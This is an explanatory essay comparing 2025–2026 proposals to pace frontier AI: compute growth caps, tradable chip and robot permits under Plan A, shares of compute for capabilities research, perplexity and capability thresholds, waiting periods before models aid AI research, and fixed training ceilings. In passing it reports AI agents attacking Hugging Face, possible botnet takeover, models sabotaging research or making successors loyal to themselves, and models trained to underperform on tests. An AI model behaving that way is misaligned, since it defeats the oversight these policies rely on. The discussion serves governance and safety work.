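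The worry about idle chips also applies to Nardo's schedule. Its limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/600 of the compute projected for the Abilene site's training run. Developers would presumably have bought fewer chips under a cap, but much of that compute overhang would probably remain, because companies also buy chips to serve customers. For similar reasons, one commenter on the original post wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

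Other readers doubted that anyone would accept a baseline that the leading developer had already passed. One argued that the limit should start from the current frontier, because otherwise every company without its own GPT-4 would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029. Nardo replied that setting the baseline on the day of the negotiations rewards stalling. If training compute is growing fivefold a year, each year of delay makes the limit about three times higher in every later year. Nardo therefore declared 1 January 2022 the "Schelling date", a date that everyone can settle on because it stands out.

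That date seems no more significant than any other. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 20 times the compute that the schedule allowed for that year. The mismatch has since grown. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, when the schedule's limit was 4 × 10^24. Read literally, Nardo's rule would prohibit all of them. A government could avoid this problem by keeping the factor of 1.58 but starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027, though its limit for 2032 would be 50 times Nardo's.

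Nardo also argued that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The commenter replied that those powers could threaten other countries with embargo or invasion, whereas GPT-4 gave OpenAI no way to enforce its lead, and that most of the few countries outside the treaty had built nuclear weapons. Nardo answered that the post proposed a target rather than a treaty, and that the 2°C target had been useful despite similar problems. That is a fair defense of setting a goal, but the claimed benefits of a fixed factor, such as predictability for investors and assurance about rivals, depend on developers obeying it.

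Another commenter proposed replacing compute with a basket of benchmarks and allowing average scores to rise by no more than a set percentage each year. This would count gains from better algorithms and fine-tuning as well as from larger runs. The commenter later noted that developers could avoid the limit by moving into fields the basket didn't cover, and suggested adding each new field at the level that existing language models could reach. In the replies, the idea became a hybrid in which regulators would still limit training compute but would adjust the limit using the basket, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation.

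In 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommended that the government adjust rules on how companies allocate their compute using a measure of frontier capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests that are harder to game. Adjusting a growth cap this way would keep it closer to the capabilities that people worry about. But developers could not calculate the 2030 limit today, as they could with a fixed growth factor, and they would have a new reason to influence the choice of tests.

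## The case for an adjustable, tradable growth allowance

Some writers would make an adjustable limit tradable. Governments would set a total, change it when necessary, and let companies buy and sell shares of it. The most detailed such plan is in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project in which a group of countries limits the growth of computing hardware and robots.

### Dividing a total among companies

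Tradable allowances come from pollution control. A government sets a limit on total pollution and issues permits that add up to it. Companies that can cut back cheaply sell permits to companies that can't, so meeting the limit costs less than if every company had to make the same cut. With compute, the permits would go to the developers who expected to earn the most from extra chips. The permit price would also show how tight the limit was, because permits would be almost worthless if nobody wanted more compute than it allowed.

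In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue for such a market on grounds of efficiency, access and sustainability. In their view, developers neglect efficiency because using more resources is a simpler way to improve a model. The cost of competing at that scale has sidelined academics and smaller companies, and growing energy use harms the environment. If every unit of compute required a permit, developers would have a reason to use less.

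The incentive to use compute more efficiently is less welcome to people who want to slow AI down. A developer that learned to train the same model with half the compute could sell its spare permits or use them to train a better model. If it used them, capabilities would rise without any increase in total compute.

Trading also works poorly when the cap is meant to limit the largest training run. Suppose five developers may each use 10^26 FLOP a year for training. If they can trade, one of them can buy the other four's allowances and train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The total hasn't changed, but the largest possible run is five times as large. Tradable permits therefore suit a limit on total compute, and regulators who also want to limit the largest run would need a separate rule.

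### How Plan A's permits would work

In *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project recommends a strategy called Plan A but does not predict that it will be followed. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries have to locate compute before they can limit it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Each country declares its chips, and inspectors check the declarations against the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The countries then move the chips to licensed data centers, which the other side can audit with monitoring technology that Alexander thinks would take one to two years to get ready. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips,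 so auditors there can check that new chips also go to licensed sites.

By 2032, the participating countries have confined AI-run industry to special economic zones and agreed that their total production of compute and robots may grow no more than fourfold a year. The United States' cap that year is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100 equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip). The compute figure is 25 times the world's total AI compute at the start of 2029 in the scenario.

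According to Buteau in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments then auction the permits. Companies want far more robots and chips than the caps allow, so they bid up the price until demand matches supply. In the scenario, a robot permit costs around $200,000. A company would pay up to the lifetime profit it expected from a robot after the costs of building and running it, so the price would rise as robots became more useful or cheaper to make.

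The auction revenue pays for a citizens' dividend. If the U.S. government sold all 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. It could repeat that sale every year only if permits expired. If permits were permanent and their number had quadrupled in a year, the government could sell only the 60 million new ones, which would raise about $35,000 per American.

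Either amount would cover the initial dividend, which Alexander puts at $25,000 per person in 2033. He reports that the dividend is pegged to compute and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for extreme deflation. Paying that to every American would cost more than four times what the world economy now produces in a year.

The dividend matters politically because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast episode about the plan. But the dividend depends on an economic boom that may not happen. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* notes that critics dispute the scenario's assumptions about the returns to automating research and how quickly AI would spread through the economy. If the boom were smaller, permits would sell for less and the dividend would shrink.

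Ordinary computers would stay outside the permit system at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, this exemption would be reconsidered if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, because someone might then be able to gather enough consumer chips for a dangerous project without attracting attention. Governments could introduce tradable permits for those chips, require designs that don't work for AI training, or allow unlimited production of the redesigned chips while requiring permits for the rest.

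### Which growth figure applies to what

Summaries of Plan A give several growth rates, partly because they describe different quantities. The table separates them.

| Figure | Annual factor | Quantity | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth | 4 | Cap on production of compute and robots | In force by 2032 |
| 0.7 OOMs a year | 5 | Growth of the compute stock in the scenario | 2030 to 2033 |
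| 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs a year | 1.3 to 2 | Growth of the compute stock in the scenario | 2034 to 2040 |
| One doubling a year | 2 | Cap on growth, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it | Early 2030s |
| About 85% | 1.85 | Growth of GDP in the scenario | 2032–33 |
| 50% | 1.5 | Economic growth in the scenario | 2032 |

The fourfold limit is the rule the countries agree to. The figures in OOMs, from one of the scenario's supplements, describe how the compute stock grows as a result of that rule and the rest of the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox mention the yearly doubling right after the 85% figure for GDP, so they probably mean a limit on economic growth that countries enforce through compute permits. The doubling also happens to match the fastest growth of the compute stock after 2034.

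A fourfold cap on production is compatible with roughly fivefold growth in the stock up to 2033, since some of that growth comes before the cap. If production then grew fourfold every year, the stock would soon grow at nearly the same rate, because about three-quarters of all chips would be less than a year old. So the cap can't explain the slower growth after 2033. For the stock to no more than double each year, the countries would have to tighten the cap, or something else would have to limit production.

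A cap of fourfold annual growth would be well above current rates. In 2025, Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, estimated in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year. At those rates, the cap would restrain nobody and permits would cost almost nothing.

The limit becomes strict in the scenario because robots and advanced AI make it possible to build chips and data centers much faster. By contrast, Epoch AI expects that if current conditions continue, each tenfold increase in compute will add about a year to the time needed to build it. On that estimate, OpenAI would get a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, instead of around 2030 as current trends imply.

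### Why Plan A lets hardware grow

Unlike Nardo's proposal, Plan A caps the growth of total hardware, not the growth of the largest training run. A developer could use a larger share of its chips for one run, as long as the resulting model stayed below a capability ceiling that the United States and China would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would stop raising the ceiling for a while, with AI about as capable as the best human experts.

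The plan is designed to slow software progress more than any other part of AI progress. Companies must publish their algorithms, so they gain less from inventing better ones, and governments can ban techniques they consider dangerous. Publication alone may not slow research much. One participant in the online discussion of the scenario reported that Dean had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

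Regulation would require governments to bargain over which techniques to ban. In the scenario, a practice is banned everywhere once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this arrangement merely gives powerful countries better information when they force others to comply. An adjustable limit has the same weakness if the participating countries have not agreed in advance on what would justify a change.

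Alexander's defense of the plan also answers the commenter who asked Nardo why a limit should rise at all. He thinks the greatest danger of moving too slowly is that the agreement will collapse before anyone makes good use of it. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, and by his count the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. A hidden project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed might also produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Plan A therefore uses the growing compute stock to run large numbers of expert-level AIs, many of them working on alignment, while the agreement holds.

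AI Futures Project prefers progress from more hardware to progress from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, partly because algorithms can leak. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its hidden project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The hidden project can copy the legal projects' algorithms but not their chips, so it has less to take if they make fewer algorithmic advances.

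### Davidson's "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that AI will need to slow down but thinks Plan A could make a later failure much more dangerous. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing compute stock to flammable material piling up while a city tries to keep a fire outside its gates. The fire represents an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace. Plan A holds this back by restricting software from about 2030, but the hardware that would feed it keeps growing.

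Davidson calculates how much faster the explosion would then be. Three years of growth at 0.7 OOMs add up to 2.1 OOMs, so the compute stock is about 100 times larger by the start of 2033. Another year at that rate and six years at 0.2 OOMs add 1.9 OOMs, which multiplies the stock by roughly 100 again by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases therefore make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and four make it 5^4 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

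The 2040 figure depends heavily on the later growth rate. The speed-up would be about 240 times at the bottom of the supplement's range, 0.1 OOMs a year, and about 1,600 times at the top. The calculation also assumes that the same relationship holds across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Some steps in research, such as an experiment that has to run for a week, take the same time regardless of the number of chips. The estimate of 25 times for 2033 is easier to believe than the claim that a year's progress could fit into a day.

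Besides the danger from chips, governments would have a list of techniques that had been published but banned, and a country leaving the deal could adopt them almost immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to start one first if it feared that another was about to.

How much the extra danger matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson considers it minor if AI would almost certainly destroy humanity anyway. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could make things much worse. He also worries that sharing algorithms and letting China nearly catch up in compute would make China more likely to win a race if the deal failed.

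Plan A's main answer to the overhang is to make the hardware easy to destroy. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan addresses the overhang in a supplement and through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If one side breaks the deal, the other stops the messages and destroys the data centers.

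Davidson doubts that this would happen quickly enough, or at all. A cheater might have days before anyone noticed, long enough to copy its model out of the data center or prepare to defend the site. The victim would then have to choose between joining the race and destroying both sides' compute, at enormous cost to its own economy. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which are a far milder restriction.

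His alternative is to ban the construction of new compute and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through software. Less hardware would then be available if the agreement failed. He also thinks governments could change course more easily. If better software proved too hard to control, they could allow more chips, whereas a country that had spent years building data centers would be very reluctant to tear them down.

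Davidson concedes that growth through compute is probably safer while the deal holds. With plenty of chips, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, but a shortage may push them towards smaller models whose reasoning humans can't follow. Software is also more likely to leak to hidden projects, though better security and algorithms that work only at large scale would help. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but leans towards starting with software.

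AI Futures Project is open to limits on hardware. When a commenter proposed destroying much of the existing chip stock and dismantling the supply chain, one of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The author worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter more if there were little legal compute. Chips that inspectors had missed would stay at 1.5% of the total under a freeze, but would fall to about 0.015% if the legal stock grew 100-fold.

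In a supplement on the plan's assumptions, co-author Thomas Larsen acknowledges that building more data centers makes verification more important and a breakdown more dangerous. He considers the buildup worthwhile only if rapid scaling has large benefits, inspectors can verify what the data centers are doing, and the threat to destroy them is reliable. Davidson mainly disputes the last condition, and if he is right, Larsen's own requirements for letting the hardware grow are not met.

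## The case for limiting something other than training compute

Davidson and AI Futures Project disagree about how fast hardware should grow, but neither focuses on the size of the largest training run. Most other pacing proposals from 2026 also leave training runs uncapped and would instead limit the share of compute spent on improving AI, the measured capability of models, or the use of new models in AI research.

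### Why attention moved away from training runs

By 2026, much of the worry about fast progress concerned AI systems that help build their successors. The economics blog Noahpinion wrote in August that the biggest question in the pacing debate was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. A cap on compute growth addresses that use only indirectly, since better algorithms can make up for missing compute.

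Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, speaking in a personal capacity. The staff member said that much of the acceleration in AI research appeared to come from using compute more efficiently, so limits based on compute alone would miss it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would regulate large developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP, but would eventually replace that threshold with a measure of capability, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

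*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists the inputs that a slowdown could reduce: training compute, compute for experiments, and human and AI labor. The alternative is a safeguard that makes developers use these inputs less efficiently. A growth cap on single runs restricts only training compute.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the best-known argument for slowing down without capping training runs. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

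Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers had more capable models to study. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on when it comes, whereas a growth cap slows developers every year.

Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Amodei did not specify a rate of progress, and he warned that some coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace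 AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime, since passing laws can take time.

### A cap on the share of compute for capabilities research

A week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, AI Futures Project suggested that the U.S. government regulate how companies divide their compute. Each frontier company would use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies could keep earning money from their chips, which would make the rule easier to accept than one that left the chips idle. If the government raised the share for customers to 100%, the rule would become a pause.

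The publication requirement means auditors don't have to separate safety research from capabilities research, which is hard because most projects contain some of both. A company could still use its safety allocation to improve its models, but it would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and later raise it to 25%. The exceptions to the publication requirement would need some testing before that increase, because companies that had to publish everything might avoid using their best algorithms in safety experiments.

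Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders. Otherwise, a developer could sell compute to another firm, count it as serving customers, and buy back the training data that the firm produced with it.

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed capping capabilities research directly. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Capabilities research would include experiments with algorithms, data generation, training and the internal use of AI agents for any of these. Work that improved both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

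Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. Governments would need to use the time to set up a longer-lasting arrangement, such as Plan A or Plan S, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research covers the experiments that a cap on single runs leaves out, such as those behind GPT-5. But it might not shrink the largest run. Suppose a developer uses 10% of its compute for its largest run and 56% for other capabilities research. Under a 15% cap, it could keep the run at full size and cut the other research to 5%.

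The two rules also act differently over time. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces the compute for capabilities research to less than a quarter of its previous amount. If the company's total compute keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, capabilities research returns to its old level in just under two years and stays about two years behind where it would have been. A growth cap set below the trend widens the gap every year. A government could do the same by repeatedly lowering the permitted share, though eventually there would be little left to cut.

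AI Futures Project sees a related weakness in its own proposal. A constant share provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. That time would be more valuable later, when progress is more dangerous and more capable AIs could help with safety research.

The share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research is harder to check than the size of a training run, because somebody has to classify everything the company's chips do. On the website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each company publish its figures about every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research. They admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely and that there are many edge cases.

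A growth cap would avoid most of this sorting, but enforcing it might still require the logs. As Larsen and Dean point out, a company can evade any restriction on compute by hiding or misreporting some of its use. To be confident that a developer has not exceeded a growth cap, an inspector must know that the developer isn't secretly using other chips for a larger run.

### A limit on measured capability

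On 22 November 2026, Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity has tracked the progress of OpenAI's models for years and could become a shared measure for the industry.

To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text that it did not see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer records the probability of the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, the formula is:

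log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and p_1 to p_N are the recorded probabilities. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as it would be between two equally likely tokens.

The table's scores, which measure OpenAI's models on the company's internal code, come from Pachocki's post. The middle columns show those scores converted with the formula. The probability is a geometric mean.

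| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further major capabilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score they will not exceed until they can better understand and monitor their models. One milestone he gives as an example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once developers reached that milestone, they would move on to the next limit. He does not specify the first score or a date.

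A perplexity limit would catch improvements in pre-training that a cap on compute growth misses. After watching OpenAI's models solve a series of open mathematical problems, Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid succession of such improvements as soon as 2027. If they allowed a developer to reach a score of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the training would count for less under a FLOP limit, but a perplexity limit would apply as before.

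Perplexity is also easier to predict than most tests of capability. A developer can use scaling laws to estimate a large model's perplexity fairly well from smaller runs, then check it during training and stop if the model reaches the limit. A new algorithm could make the estimate wrong, but the developer would find out before the run finished.

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with the measure. Developers use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not reflect some major advances outside pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

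The limits are hard to space sensibly because the lowest possible score is unknown. If it were 0.60, a move from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that a better model could still eliminate. If it were 0.40, the same move would remove only 22%. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as scores approach the minimum.

Developers' models can differ in average error per token for reasons unrelated to intelligence. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, and that shorter tokens are easier to predict. If two models each have a total error of 1,000 on a passage, the average is 1.0 for a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens but only 0.77 for one that splits it into 1,300. Measuring average error per character on a standard text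 would remove this distortion, though a model trained on similar text would still have an advantage.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that labs' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

Perplexity's failure to capture gains from post-training is a more serious weakness. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from methods other than pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored better than either. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, which would help, but each addition makes the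 rule harder to apply. A growth cap that counted all training compute would at least include post-training.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety techniques. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, this would mainly mean showing that people could still monitor its models.

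Unlike the yearly rate that OpenAI suggested in May 2023, these limits would not rise on a schedule, so they could stay in place for years or go up several times in a few months. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. One missing detail is how to compare AI with people. Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as the closest approximation of a model's IQ, but give no human score on that scale.

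Altman and Brockman's essay also doesn't say who would check the limits or what would happen to a developer that broke them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. They rely on standards shared by the labs. They say that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

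*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation for frontier developers based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he preferred capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the government could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. He proposed no values for these thresholds.

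An agency would have to start almost from scratch. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' published capability thresholds differ substantially, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one. Developers might also train a model to do badly on the official tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by using AI to review the company's research, but either check takes much more work than adding up FLOP.

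### A waiting period before new models do AI research

AI Futures Project also suggested a rule aimed directly at AI systems that help build their successors. A company would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finished training before using it in AI research. It could still sell the model in the meantime, so the public would probably get to use new models before they began to speed up research. With the delay, it would also take longer for an AI to become capable enough to sabotage that research or make the next model loyal to itself.

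Unlike a growth cap, this rule would have its largest effect when progress was fastest. A developer would lose little by using older models if new ones added little to research, but nine months would be a major delay if each model could greatly speed up the creation of the next. AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly, since they would expect it to have little effect.

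Amodei's "speed limit" works much the same way. He distinguishes AI that assists human researchers from full RSI, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Diario TI reports that he wants developers to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

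The next table compares the three waiting periods. The lag is how far a company's research assistants would be behind the newest model, assuming the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising by 14 points a year. The last column adds up six waits because Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once RSI took off.

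| Rule | Wait | Lag in index points | Six waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | 0.5 | 12 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 2.3 to 3.5 | 12 to 18 months |
| AI Futures Project's suggestion | 9 months | 10.5 | 4.5 years |

These totals are the most that six waits could add, because humans and older models would continue the research during each wait and several waits could overlap. Even 12 weeks is very little time for the work that Amodei says a slowdown should make possible. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

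Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether it is keeping to the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. Embedded evaluators could check, but Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access the labs promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would help because they would record which model each internal agent used and which research jobs it started.

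A waiting period is easy to state, but it does not limit the size of training runs. A developer could make its next run ten times larger and then wait the required number of days. Human researchers could also continue to improve algorithms.

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights (the trained parameters). This was the only step in Amodei's November essay that directly affected a large training run. Small-scale internal research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the decision.

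Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original start date, but Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay probably happened, but it is small compared with the effect of a growth cap. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a cap of twofold growth would put developers about 30 weeks further behind each year.

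## The case against any growth allowance

People who want to stop frontier training oppose a growth cap because it lets the largest runs get bigger every year. People who want no limit oppose it because it would hold developers back. Others expect growth to slow without a rule, in which case a cap might make little difference.

### A date set by the calendar

Under a growth cap, the limit rises whether or not anyone has learned to make the next models safe. If some amount of compute is enough to build a dangerous system, the limit will eventually reach that amount, and it will do so sooner if better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

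Suppose a dangerous system would take D FLOP with today's methods, the cap starts at C_0, and better algorithms divide the required compute by a each year. The cap would permit the system after this many years:

years = log(D ÷ C_0) ÷ log(g × a)

The table assumes that a is 3 and that D is 1,000 times C_0. The multiple of 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

| Growth in the largest run | Factor g | Years until someone may train the system |
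|---|---|---|
| Recent trend, no cap | 5 | 2.6 |
| Cap that doubles each year | 2 | 3.9 |
| Nardo's factor | 1.58 | 4.4 |
| Ceiling that stays level | 1 | 6.3 |
| Ceiling that falls by two-thirds each year | 0.33 | Never |

Even a cap that never rises permits the system after about six years. To keep the system illegal, regulators would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year or stop algorithms from improving. The calculation is rough, because algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments.

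*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for a low limit on training compute now because the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. It also calls for governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, governments would have to control who runs such models as well as who trains them.

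### Ceilings that stay level or fall

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of Grok 4's estimated compute. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Developers may use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Many are free to download, so governments could not stop people from using them but could prevent large modifications.

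Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

Better algorithms would soon make that allowance too generous. If they improve threefold a year, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 chips in about two and a half years, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, or two years of ordinary progress. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body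 could lower the ceiling immediately for 30 days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower after that.

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21. It is stricter about existing models, because member countries would have to ban possession and use of any system above the ceiling, including GPT-4. Members would review the ceiling every year, and the text states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. A new international agency could lift the ceiling if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

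Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much higher ceiling in *Keep the Future Human*. He would allow 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s, for running a model. A growth cap that started at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and doubled each year would reach his training ceiling after one year and then keep rising. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the ceiling to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something close to proof of safety. Unlike Nardo's effective training footprint, his total includes the compute of any larger model that supplied training data.

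Some readers of Nardo's proposal doubted that anyone would accept a limit below what the leading developer had already used. Scher and colleagues point to arms control treaties that set such limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Rivals gave up similar weapons under those treaties, but the United States would give up more than China under a ceiling on AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American lead.

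### Replies to the case for a halt

A growth cap sets a maximum, so governments could still require developers to pass safety tests before each training run. This largely answers the objection that the cap rises on a fixed schedule. But governments would then rely on the tests to keep dangerous systems out, and someone would have to judge the results, so a cap adopted for its simplicity would lose much of that advantage.

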